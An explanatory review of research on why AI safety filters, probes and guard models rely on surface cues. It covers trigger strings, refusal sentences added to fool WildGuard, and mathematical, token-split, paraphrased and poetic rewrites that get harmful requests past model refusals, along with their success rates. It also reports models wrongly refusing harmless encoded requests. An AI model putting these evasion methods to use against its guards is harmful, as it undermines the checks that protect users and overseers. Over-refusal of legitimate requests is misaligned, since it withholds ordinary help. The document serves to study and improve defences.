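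*The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models, meaning that the probe scored the harmless prompt higher than the harmful one in more than nine out of ten pairs. If the probe had only lost its information, AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5, the level of guessing. The result shows that the probe depended strongly on the removed words, but something in the remaining text must also have pushed the scores in the wrong direction.

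*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on intact sentences. The researchers made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence pattern, for example by replacing a weapon with bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites to break the pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the combinations they retested. The probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased, as well as which words they contain.

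Standard tests had not revealed the problem. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short runs of words, scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test. If word counts can separate a dataset's harmful and harmless examples, a high score on it is poor evidence that a detector is responding to harm rather than to particular words.

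### Trigger strings and refusals

Filters against prompt attacks have a similar weakness. They look for instructions meant to override a model's original task, including instructions hidden in a web page or document. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five of these filters on 113 harmless prompts containing strings common in attacks, then on the same prompts with the strings removed. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each filter rejected.

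| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with trigger strings | Same prompts, strings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give a fairer comparison than the first two, which use different prompts from each other. In the last two, trigger strings raise false refusals by about 11 points for Lakera Guard and 30 for ProtectAI v2. Li and colleagues report an increase of up to 50%, which reflects the difference between the first two columns for Lakera Guard. Most of that difference must come from something else about the 113 prompts.

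Shortcuts can make the same system miss attacks and reject harmless content. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents trained to resist prompt attacks, found that the defences missed 73% to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual cues and wrongly rejected 25% to 71% of harmless content.

Filters that check answers can also learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuard's training data and found 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". The label is correct for a plain refusal, but an answer can include a sentence of refusal and still give harmful instructions. The training data contained no examples of such answers.

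Feng and colleagues added refusal sentences to the start of harmful answers and changed nothing else. For 37.7% of the 282 harmful answers in one test set, at least one of three such sentences made the filter WildGuard change its verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three unrelated control sentences did so for only 0.7%. In two filters trained on more varied safe answers, refusal sentences changed about 5% of verdicts, close to the rate for the control sentences.

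The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. The first two words of one refusal changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, and the full sentence changed 21.4%. The end of the sentence alone had no effect. A guard that added up separate word scores would not behave this way, so WildGuard must be responding partly to the combined meaning of the words.

Feng and colleagues reduced this shortcut by identifying and switching off the internal components most responsible for it, between 0.7% and 8.6% of those in each guard. Across seven guards, the average share of verdicts changed by refusals fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average recall on unaltered answers rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. Refusal wording may be easier to separate from harm than the general vocabulary that Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct for.

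### How far the comparison with a phrase list holds

A phrase list is an extreme case of a filter that gives every word or phrase a score and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. Each listed phrase scores enough to block the message alone, and everything else scores zero. A trained filter that relies on shortcuts is more like one that gives many words small scores, some of them negative.

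The two should fail in a similar way when someone splits the text. A guard that has learned to react to "lemon" may not react once a stray space changes the word's tokens. This is an inference from the studies above, which changed, added or removed whole words and sentences but did not split words. It fits the earlier result for Llama Guard, which blocked far fewer requests once they were in code.

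The matching rule blocks any prompt that contains a listed phrase, so adding harmless words before or after the phrase makes no difference. But such words can change a trained filter's decision, as NemoGuard's 135 mistakes show. A wrapper could also change the decision, either from block to allow or from allow to block.

Trained filters can also learn exceptions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses an earlier test of four hate-speech detectors. The detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, although a list of the same swear words would have blocked it. But they wrongly flagged most of the messages in which members of a group used a reclaimed slur about themselves. The paper attributes this difference to training data, where harmless swearing is common and friendly uses of slurs are not. The *GLiGuard* paper (2026) reports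 that its guard model has a similar weakness with figurative language, such as harmless uses of "burn it down".

Sabadin and colleagues compared five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, on harmful and harmless messages that looked alike, in eleven languages. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

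Trained filters use some cues other than words. Li and colleagues put two harmless questions in one prompt and found that a version of Llama 3 trained to resist prompt attacks refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. A phrase list would ignore the questions' positions. When a model had been trained on a cipher, the probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) could detect harm in text enciphered with it, which a list of English words could not do. Their AUROC was as high as 0.9885.

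Trained filters can also depend on how bluntly a request is worded. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, keeping the intent the same. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary messages, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy, varied less, flagging 76% of the blunt versions and 59% of the indirect ones.

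Karne also shifted the internal activations of another guard, Qwen3Guard, by the average difference between blunt and indirect versions of requests. With the text unchanged, the guard flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the main model would answer, up from 26%. Qwen3Guard had apparently learned to treat bluntness in general, rather than just a set of words, as a sign of harm.

### Training on matched examples

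Developers can remove a shortcut learned from the training data by changing that data. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes pairing harmful training prompts with harmless ones that cover the same topic and share as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible. A word that appears equally often under both labels, like "cake" in the bakery's table, has an LMI of zero, so the word alone doesn't help the guard tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

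The choice of harmless training examples affects how well a retrained filter works. Karne first trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings. This raised its recall from 24% to 98% on requests that the main model would answer, but it also made the guard flag more harmless text. A version trained on both harmful and harmless requests, each in a range of wordings, reached 89% recall. Karne also tried adding harmless prompts from a benchmark of requests that models often refuse by mistake. This undid all the improvement on other benchmarks, because the guard learned a new shortcut of treating indirect phrasing as a sign of safety.

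### A production guard retrained on six threats

Developers could respond to this evidence by retraining a filter whenever a new form appears. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report doing this with a small commercial guard at Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. Between April and June 2026, they retrained it on six threats that had got past it in live use. Three were disguises: rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play, and mathematical-symbolic obfuscation, which presents a request as a set of equations. The other three were kinds of harmful content that the guard had not learned to recognise.

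For each threat, Sangfor's security team confirmed the problem and supplied at least 30 examples. Language models then produced about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat was a new disguise, the harmful and harmless examples all used it, so that the guard would not learn to block the disguise itself. The system kept the examples that the current guard misclassified or classified with low confidence, plus some easier ones, and trained a new version on these and all the earlier data. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the team's previous method.

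The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100, before the first round and after the sixth.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation | 57.95 | 97.00 |

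The guard was trained on the mathematical threat last, after five rounds on other threats. Those five rounds raised its score on the mathematical threat from 57.95 to 68.67, and the final round raised it to 97.00. Training on other threats helped a little, but most of the improvement came from examples of the mathematical form.

Unlike DecipherGuard's test, this one included harmless requests in the disguised form. It had 413 harmful and 497 harmless requests, so a guard that blocked all of them would have scored about 62. The retrained guard scored 97, so it must have distinguished most of the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues did not test it with the telltale words removed from the equations, so it may still rely on them.

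The improvement also carried over to a published attack that uses formal logic, which Ming and colleagues reproduced but left out of the training data. The guard's F1 score on this attack rose from 71.47 to 92.36. The test contained only harmful requests, so these scores mean the guard went from blocking about 56% of them to about 86%, which still let through about one in seven.

Retraining did little harm to scores on general safety benchmarks. Five of the six scores rose between the first version and the last, and the sixth, on OpenAI's moderation dataset, fell from 77.00 to 76.76 after dropping to 73.76 in between. When Ming and colleagues repeated the process with three other base models, the largest fall on any general benchmark was 1.7 points.

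The "before" scores probably make the improvement look larger than it was, because Ming and colleagues built the six tests largely from harmful requests the guard had allowed and harmless ones it had blocked in live traffic. The original guard would presumably have done better on a random sample of the same kinds of request.

Retraining also starts only after someone has noticed a threat, so the first people to use a new form of attack may get through. Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 threats that arose in those months. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language too, and the security team had to take over.

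## Comparing split text, mathematical notation and full reformulation

A request written as mathematics may get past safety filters because its phrases are split up, because it looks like mathematics, or because its original words are gone. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* by sending the same harmful requests to language models in several altered forms. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (2024) reported an average attack success rate of 73.6% across 13 models for requests rewritten as symbolic mathematics.

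Zhang and colleagues concluded that mathematical notation alone contributes little and that full reformulation accounts for most of the effect. Their results show a large difference between the two, but its cause is uncertain because the study lacks two controls. The results also show effects of splitting and framing that don't appear in the paper's averages.

### What each condition preserved

The table describes the conditions by how much of the original request they left in place.

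| Condition | What it preserved | Where the mathematics came in | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Everything | Nowhere | 8 |
| Split, framing A | Every word, in six pieces | A problem built around the pieces | 4 |
| Split, framing B | Every word, in the same six pieces | A different problem built around the pieces | 4 |
| Inserted symbols | Every word, in one readable text | Symbols scattered through the text | 4 |
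| Full reformulation | The meaning, more or less | The whole request became a problem | 8 |

The two splits and the inserted symbols are surface disruptions, and a simple program can produce and reverse them. Another language model wrote the full reformulations in three versions that used different branches of mathematics.

The harmful requests came from two public benchmarks, 159 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The eight models were GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Each model received each altered request once, and an automated judge, GPT-5-Nano, labelled each answer a jailbreak or a refusal.

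The study measured the models' responses and did not test a safety filter separately. GPT-5's provider blocked some requests about biology before they reached the model. The researchers ran Llama and Vicuna on their own computers so that no provider's filter would interfere. When the paper attributes a result to "safety filters", it usually means a model's trained refusals.

The split also disrupted phrase matching only mildly. Suppose a customer of the bakery writes, "Please send a lemon cake to the office before noon on Friday". Cutting these twelve words into six pieces of two separates five of the eleven pairs of adjacent words, including "lemon" and "cake", but leaves the other six together. A filter using a list of two-word phrases would miss some of its entries and still find others, while one using a list of single words would find all of them.

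### The same split under two framings

The two split conditions come closest to isolating the effect of the framing, because they contain the same six pieces. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench for the four models that received the surface disruptions:

| Condition | GPT-4o-Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12.6% | 10.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
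| Split, framing A | 30.2% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.7% | 15.4% |
| Split, framing B | 17.6% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Inserted symbols | 20.8% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

Framing A had the higher rate on every model, and on three of them the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On GPT-4o-Mini, 48 of the 159 requests succeeded under framing A and 28 under framing B. The paper doesn't report how many requests succeeded under both. The evidence is weakest if none did, so that 48 succeeded only under A and 28 only under B. If the framing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time, and any overlap would make it rarer. The same calculation gives about 4% for Gemini and about 1% for Llama. Claude answered too few requests under either framing for a comparison.

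Framing A scored higher on JailbreakBench too, with 22% against 10% on GPT-4o-Mini, 14% against 3% on Gemini and 9% against 7% on Llama. Claude was at zero under both framings. Zhang and colleagues also sent each altered request with its text written twice in a row. Framing A again scored higher on every model except Claude, on both benchmarks.

So breaking up the text cannot be the whole explanation, since the same pieces gave different results. But the comparison doesn't tell us whether mathematics helps a split request get through. Let s be the effect of splitting, and a and b the effects of the two framings, all in percentage points. If the effects simply add together, the averages give

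8.0 + s + a = 15.4

8.0 + s + b = 7.4

Subtracting one from the other gives a − b = 8.0, but the data don't determine s. If framing A has no effect, splitting causes the higher success rate by adding 7.4 points, and framing B takes away 8.0. If framing B has no effect, framing A causes the higher rate by adding 8.0 points, and splitting takes away 0.6. Only a test of split text without any mathematics around it would decide between these explanations.

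A further complication is that s includes more than splitting. Every surface disruption came with an instruction about how to treat the text, so the wrapper changed along with the text. The two framings may also have differed in how clearly they showed that the pieces belonged together.

The inserted symbols test whether the look of mathematics matters when there is no problem to solve. They raised the average by about two points over the unaltered requests. This condition can still involve segmentation, because a symbol can land in the middle of a phrase.

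### Averages on matched models

The paper's abstract says that the surface disruptions "perform no better than unencoded baselines", meaning the unaltered requests. The comparison on HarmBench is between an average of 11.0% for the three surface disruptions across four models and 10.0% for the unaltered requests across eight. The four models not tested with the surface disruptions averaged 12.0% on unaltered requests, largely because Vicuna answered 22.0% of them and Gemini 3 Flash 16.4%.

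On the same four models, the rate for unaltered requests is 8.0%. Framing A nearly doubles that rate, the inserted symbols raise it slightly, and framing B leaves it about the same. On JailbreakBench, the unaltered rate falls from 7.1% to 5.8% when the models match. The rate there is 11.3% for framing A, 10.3% for the inserted symbols and 5.0% for framing B.

Averaging over models also hides effects in opposite directions. On GPT-4o-Mini, 20 of the 159 unaltered requests succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with the result) of 8.3% to 18.6%. With framing A, 48 succeeded, with an interval of 23.6% to 37.7%. The intervals do not overlap, so on this model the altered requests clearly succeeded more often than the unaltered ones.

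Claude went the other way. It answered 17 of the unaltered requests, then 5 with inserted symbols, 2 under framing A and none under framing B. Leaving Claude out changes the picture considerably:

| Condition | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Split, framing A | 1.3% | 20.1% |
| Split, framing B | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Inserted symbols | 3.1% | 12.6% |

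Splitting is not harmless for the other three models, though a developer using one of them might conclude from the abstract that it is. Disguising the request this way made Claude less likely to answer. Claude may have detected the attempt or refused anything in an odd format. The study can't show which, because it didn't test harmless requests in the altered forms.

Small differences in the table are less reliable than large ones. Zhang and colleagues write that there was no random variation to report because they set the models to choose the most likely words wherever that setting was available. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, found that this setting does not make answers fully repeatable. When the same open model was rerun on the same condition, between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. On 159 requests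 that would be two to seven verdicts, and Llama's rise from 4.4% to 6.9% with inserted symbols amounts to only four requests. Llama's figure for the same condition rose to 20.1% when the text appeared twice, which is another reason not to rely on a single figure.

### What changed in the full reformulations

Full reformulations succeeded far more often than unaltered requests or surface disruptions. Averaged over the eight models and the three versions, they succeeded in 46% of cases on HarmBench and 56% on JailbreakBench. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, which is even wider on the four models that received every type of prompt.

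Zhang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the depth of the rewriting matters, not the mathematical notation itself. They reason that a filter or model can still read the original text after a surface disruption, but must work through the problem to recover the meaning after a reformulation. This explanation is plausible and fits the phrase-matching rule described earlier.

However, the experiment also varied length, complexity and formatting, and the paper says these differences prevent it from attributing the gap to depth alone. Its conclusion is less careful and calls depth "the decisive factor". The surface disruptions and the full reformulations also had different instructions around the request, so part of the gap could come from what the model was asked to do with the text.

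The rewriting could also have altered the requests. A model that turns a sentence into a mathematical problem may drop a detail or make the goal vaguer, and a vaguer request is easier to answer. The paper does not describe any check that each reformulation preserved the original request.

The judge could label an answer only as a jailbreak or a refusal, and neither label fits an answer that solves the mathematics and contains nothing harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, written by a group that includes all three of the comparison's authors, reports that their binary judge had in effect counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a jailbreak, and that no attack success rate they had "previously measured" was reportable. The paper doesn't name the comparison, but it was an earlier study of theirs with a binary judge. The 46% and 56% are therefore safer to read as the share of requests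 that the models did not refuse.

Other research on judging gives similar reasons for caution. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three general models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers people had labelled harmful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that answers obtained through a jailbreak can be much less accurate than normal ones.

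Even if the judge only counted non-refusals, the models' much lower refusal rate on reformulated requests would still need an explanation. But the results don't establish how many of the answers were harmful, or which of the differences between the conditions produced them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence in which a second model translates mathematical requests back into plain language before a filter checks them, but they did not build or test it. The learned decoders in *Blind, Not Weak* do something similar for other encodings, but they lost much of the original vocabulary when restating requests, and a mathematical reformulation has little of that vocabulary to begin with. Sangfor instead retrained the guard on harmful and harmless requests in mathematical form, which produced measured improvements.

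### The two missing controls

Grouping the conditions by what was done to the words and whether mathematics was present shows where the comparison is incomplete. The figures are for HarmBench.

| What happened to the words | No mathematics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Left in one text | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Split into six pieces | Not tested | 15.4% and 7.4% |
| Replaced | Not tested | 46% (eight models) |

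Both gaps are in the column without mathematics. If a plain split had scored 15%, we could attribute the result to the splitting rather than to framing A. If a rewrite into ordinary prose had scored 46%, the mathematics would have been unnecessary, and developers would have little reason to treat mathematical requests as a separate problem.

A cleaner experiment would hold the request fixed and change one feature at a time. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) took a similar approach with GoalFrameBench, a collection of prompt pairs. Some pairs have the same goal in different framings, and others have different goals in the same framing. The paper used them to train a detector that separates what a prompt asks for from how it is presented. The same design would suit a test of mathematical framing.

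No study has filled both gaps with the same requests, models and judge. Several have tested something close to one of them.

### Splits without mathematics

The smallest possible split leaves the visible text alone and changes only its tokens. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied this case in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. The request stays the same character for character and has no wrapper, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from how the text is split into tokens.

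Most splits had little effect. Wolf and colleagues took twenty sentences, split one token at a time in 526 places, and measured how well a version of OLMo 2 7B without chat training could predict a chosen continuation. The typical split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and nearly four in ten made it more likely. But the worst split made it about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that made it less likely, the tenth with the largest effects accounted for a third of the total effect.

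Further splits made prediction harder for every sentence tested, but at very different rates. When the researchers added up to 20 splits to each of 16 sentences, a rise common to all the sentences accounted for 36% of the variation in the results. Another 43% depended on the sentence, and the remaining 21% on which tokens were split. The number of pieces is therefore a poor guide to how much a split will disturb a model, which may partly explain why one six-way split had such different results on different models and requests.

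Token splits can also weaken refusals. For one OLMo 2 7B model, a search found splits that undermined refusal on 40% of harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues used probes to examine what had changed inside the models. A probe for the topic of the request was no less accurate than with random splits of the same size, but a probe for refusal became less accurate. The models still represented what the request was about but had lost part of the signal that normally leads them to refuse. When the researchers added that signal back into the activations, the models refused again.

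This partly answers the question about splitting, because refusal fell here with no mathematics present. It can't fill the gap in the table, though, because the 40% came from a search for the most damaging splits, and the six-way split in the comparison involved no search. Splitting tokens also requires direct control over them, which ordinary chat services don't give users because they tokenize the text themselves. Cutting a sentence between words breaks its phrases but leaves most of its tokens unchanged, whereas cutting tokens leaves the phrases whole, so even the bakery's literal list would still match "lemon cake".

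As a partial remedy, the same study by Wolf and colleagues trained models to behave the same way however the prompt was cut, using each model's behaviour on normally cut text as the target. This made the models more resistant but somewhat less accurate on ordinary benchmarks. Training on harmless prompts alone lowered the search's success rate only from 40% to 31.5%, so the training had to include harmful requests.

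*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested surface disruptions without mathematics, a closer match to visible splitting, on two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. It also tested harmless requests in the same forms and plain text in the same wrappers. Because it studied the guards, its results can't fill the missing cell, which concerns whether a model answers.

### Rewrites without mathematics

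The most careful evidence on the other gap comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the original wording and in four others. One was an ordinary paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back. Every model received the same text. The judge agreed closely with a human annotator, and a separate check confirmed that rewording had not changed what the requests asked for.

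Paraphrasing made no model significantly less safe. The share of unsafe answers fell on average from 12.4% to 11.1%. The largest rise was on GPT-4o, from 5.4% to 7.0%, and the largest fall was on DeepSeek-V3, from 18.9% to 13.8%. The tests could have missed modest effects, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but an increase close to the one for mathematical reformulation would have been obvious.

Results for individual requests were less stable than the averages. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the other four. To check for random variation, the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, and the safety verdict didn't change for any of the 370 requests. Whether the answer is safe evidently depends on the exact wording for some requests, but different requests fail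 under different wordings, so the effects largely cancel in the average.

This kind of paraphrase is a weak version of the missing control, because machine translation changes the wording but keeps the request blunt and often returns the same alarming terms. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested prose rewrites that avoided such terms. The average success rate across ten models on HarmBench rose from 10.55% to 79.10%, although the rewrites often changed the setting of the request as well.

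The loss of the alarming words could explain both results. Neither involved mathematics, and rewording had little effect when it kept those words but a large effect when it removed them. Karne's tests of blunt and indirect requests on guard models also suggest that the words matter. But the change of setting in Golchin and Wetter's rewrites could account for some of the increase they found, and they used a different judge and mostly different models from the mathematical comparison. Their 79% shows that a request can get past many models' refusals without mathematics, but not that prose works better than mathematics.

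*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests a much smaller and better controlled change. The researchers took harmless requests that models had wrongly refused and replaced one alarming word in each with a neutral synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Because the requests were harmless, the experiment is better evidence about false refusals than about harmful answers, but it shows how much a single word can affect refusals when the rest of the prompt stays the same.

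Rewriting a prompt in verse is also a full reformulation, but it uses no mathematics. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) paired harmful requests in prose with poems of the same intent. The mathematical comparison lacks such matched pairs. According to *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), success rates for verse have been up to eighteen times those for prose. That paper removed poetic devices one at a time and found none that was necessary or sufficient. The harmful answers came from the combined effect of many stylistic oddities and changed words. Mathematical reformulations may work in the same way, with no single feature responsible.

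### Whether the notation still adds something

Notation can affect whether an attack succeeds, even though other rewrites also work. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) kept the harmful content fixed, changed only its presentation, and found a success rate of 58% in abstract notation against 0% in plain form. This evidence is direct but comes from one kind of attack, and the mild effect of the inserted symbols suggests that merely looking mathematical makes little difference.

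Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, took the opposite approach, keeping the notation and changing the words. They used harmful requests written as logical formulas, which still contain ordinary words as labels. A formula about the bakery, for example, might state that there is something that is a cake and contains lemon, with "cake" and "lemon" as the labels. The choice of label makes no difference in logic, so replacing one with a synonym doesn't change the formula's form.

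The replacements nevertheless led to large differences in the share of unsafe answers for most of the models and languages tested. Atil and colleagues concluded that something besides logical form influences whether these requests succeed. They also found no consistent effect of particular logical operations. Formulas containing a negation succeeded more often on one benchmark and less often on the other.

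A request can be a real logical problem and still contain words that a phrase list or a trained guard would react to. Changing those words can change the outcome even when the mathematics stays the same. A full reformulation may remove them or leave some in place, depending on what the helper model wrote. Zhang and colleagues suspected that surviving labels of this kind had given away some of their own reformulated requests.

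Models also differ in how they handle logical notation. In English, five of the six models that Atil and colleagues tested gave far more unsafe answers to the logical versions of the HarmBench requests than to the originals. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4, gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of each. It usually explained why the action described in the formula was dangerous, and sometimes explained how to read the formula.

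## Separating the effect of the wrapper from the effect of altered text

Zhang and colleagues sent only harmful requests in their mathematical comparison, so they couldn't tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the split requests because of their content or because of their odd format.

The bakery's owner could make the same mistake. Suppose the filter is meant to block requests for the secret lemon cake recipe, and the owner tests it on 100 such requests with hyphens scattered through the words. The filter blocks all 100. A filter that recognizes the requests despite the hyphens would get this score, but so would one that blocks any message with a lot of hyphens. To tell which filter the bakery has, the owner must also test it on harmless orders hyphenated in the same way.

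### Tests that send only harmful requests

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then under eleven known attacks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

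Those three models may be robust, but they may also have failed to interpret the altered requests, learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, or answered in a form the automated evaluator couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish among these explanations. A model that rejects the format would also reject harmless requests written that way, but the benchmark contained no harmless requests to test this.

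Most research on altered requests does not test harmless ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues reviewed eleven papers and found that nine, including their own mathematical comparison, used no harmless requests. *Jailbroken* used a single harmless request to check each attack, and noted that one model refused even that. Only one of the eleven papers reported how often models wrongly treated altered harmless requests as unsafe. The rate reached 40% for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

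### The harm gap

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones:

harm gap = r(harmful) − r(harmless)

Refusal rates are written as fractions between 0 and 1, so a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a harm gap of +1. A gap of 0 means the model refuses both kinds equally often.

The harmless requests have to match the harmful ones by topic, as in Xin and colleagues' test of filters. *JailbreakBench* (2024) provides 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair contains a harmful request for a way to misuse charitable donations and a harmless question about businesses that have misused them.

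Zhang and colleagues used these 200 requests in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = +0.82. After the researchers encoded the requests, the model refused 99 of each, so the gap was 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00. A test with only the harmful requests would have shown a small improvement, from 92% refused to 99%.

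### Six cells and four models

The encoding replaced some letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the tokenizer splits the altered text into about four times as many tokens. The encoded requests also came with a wrapper, a short notice naming the encoding. To separate the effects of the two changes, Zhang and colleagues added a condition with the wrapper but no altered letters.

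| Condition | Letters | Notice about the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | No |
| Wrapped | Original | Yes |
| Encoded | Altered | Yes |

Each of the three conditions had a harmful and a harmless version, giving six cells of 100 requests each. The same group used similar controls in its study of guard models.

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all of them open. When asked, they could restate 88% to 98% of the encoded requests, so an inability to read the text explains few of the refusals. The table gives refusal rates for the plain and encoded conditions.

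| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, plain | Harmless, encoded | Plain gap | Encoded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.69 | | |

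In plain text, the models' refusal rates for harmful requests differed by as much as 0.57, mainly because Mistral refused so few. With encoding, the difference shrank to 0.08. This is barely more than chance would explain, since four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 and only rarely by more than 0.07. By contrast, the models treated harmless requests similarly in plain text but very differently once the requests were encoded.

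Mistral's results on harmful requests alone would wrongly suggest that it became much safer when requests were encoded. Its refusals rose from 38 to 91 for harmful requests, but also from 1 to 63 for harmless ones. Its harm gap fell slightly, by 0.09, which could be due to chance, unlike the falls for the other three models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a test should distinguish a model that refuses everything in a format from one that still reacts to harmful content. They take no position on whether a model should refuse all encoded text. Few people have an honest reason to swap their letters for lookalikes, and a company might reasonably decide to refuse all such messages.

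The same applies to testing a safety filter. DecipherGuard's low false-positive rate, for example, was measured only on requests in plain English. Llama wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests in plain text and 99% of encoded ones, so a low false-positive rate on ordinary text may be a poor guide to the rate on altered text.

### How much of the loss comes from the wrapper

The wrapped condition divides the loss of harm gap into two parts:

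wrapper's share = plain gap − wrapped gap

altered letters' share = wrapped gap − encoded gap

The two effects add up to the total loss. Zhang and colleagues measured all three conditions in a new run, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain gap | Wrapped gap | Encoded gap | Wrapper's share | Letters' share | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
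| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The notice alone removed most of Llama's harm gap, raising its refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 83 while every request was still in ordinary English. Qwen's loss came from the altered letters. The notice alone had almost no effect on it, with refusals of harmless requests going from 11 to 12.

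For Tülu, the wrapper again accounts for most of the loss, and the letters' share is too small to distinguish from zero. Mistral's gap appeared to widen with the wrapper, but that change could be due to chance. Because the models differ, a developer can't measure the wrapper's effect on one model and subtract it from another's results.

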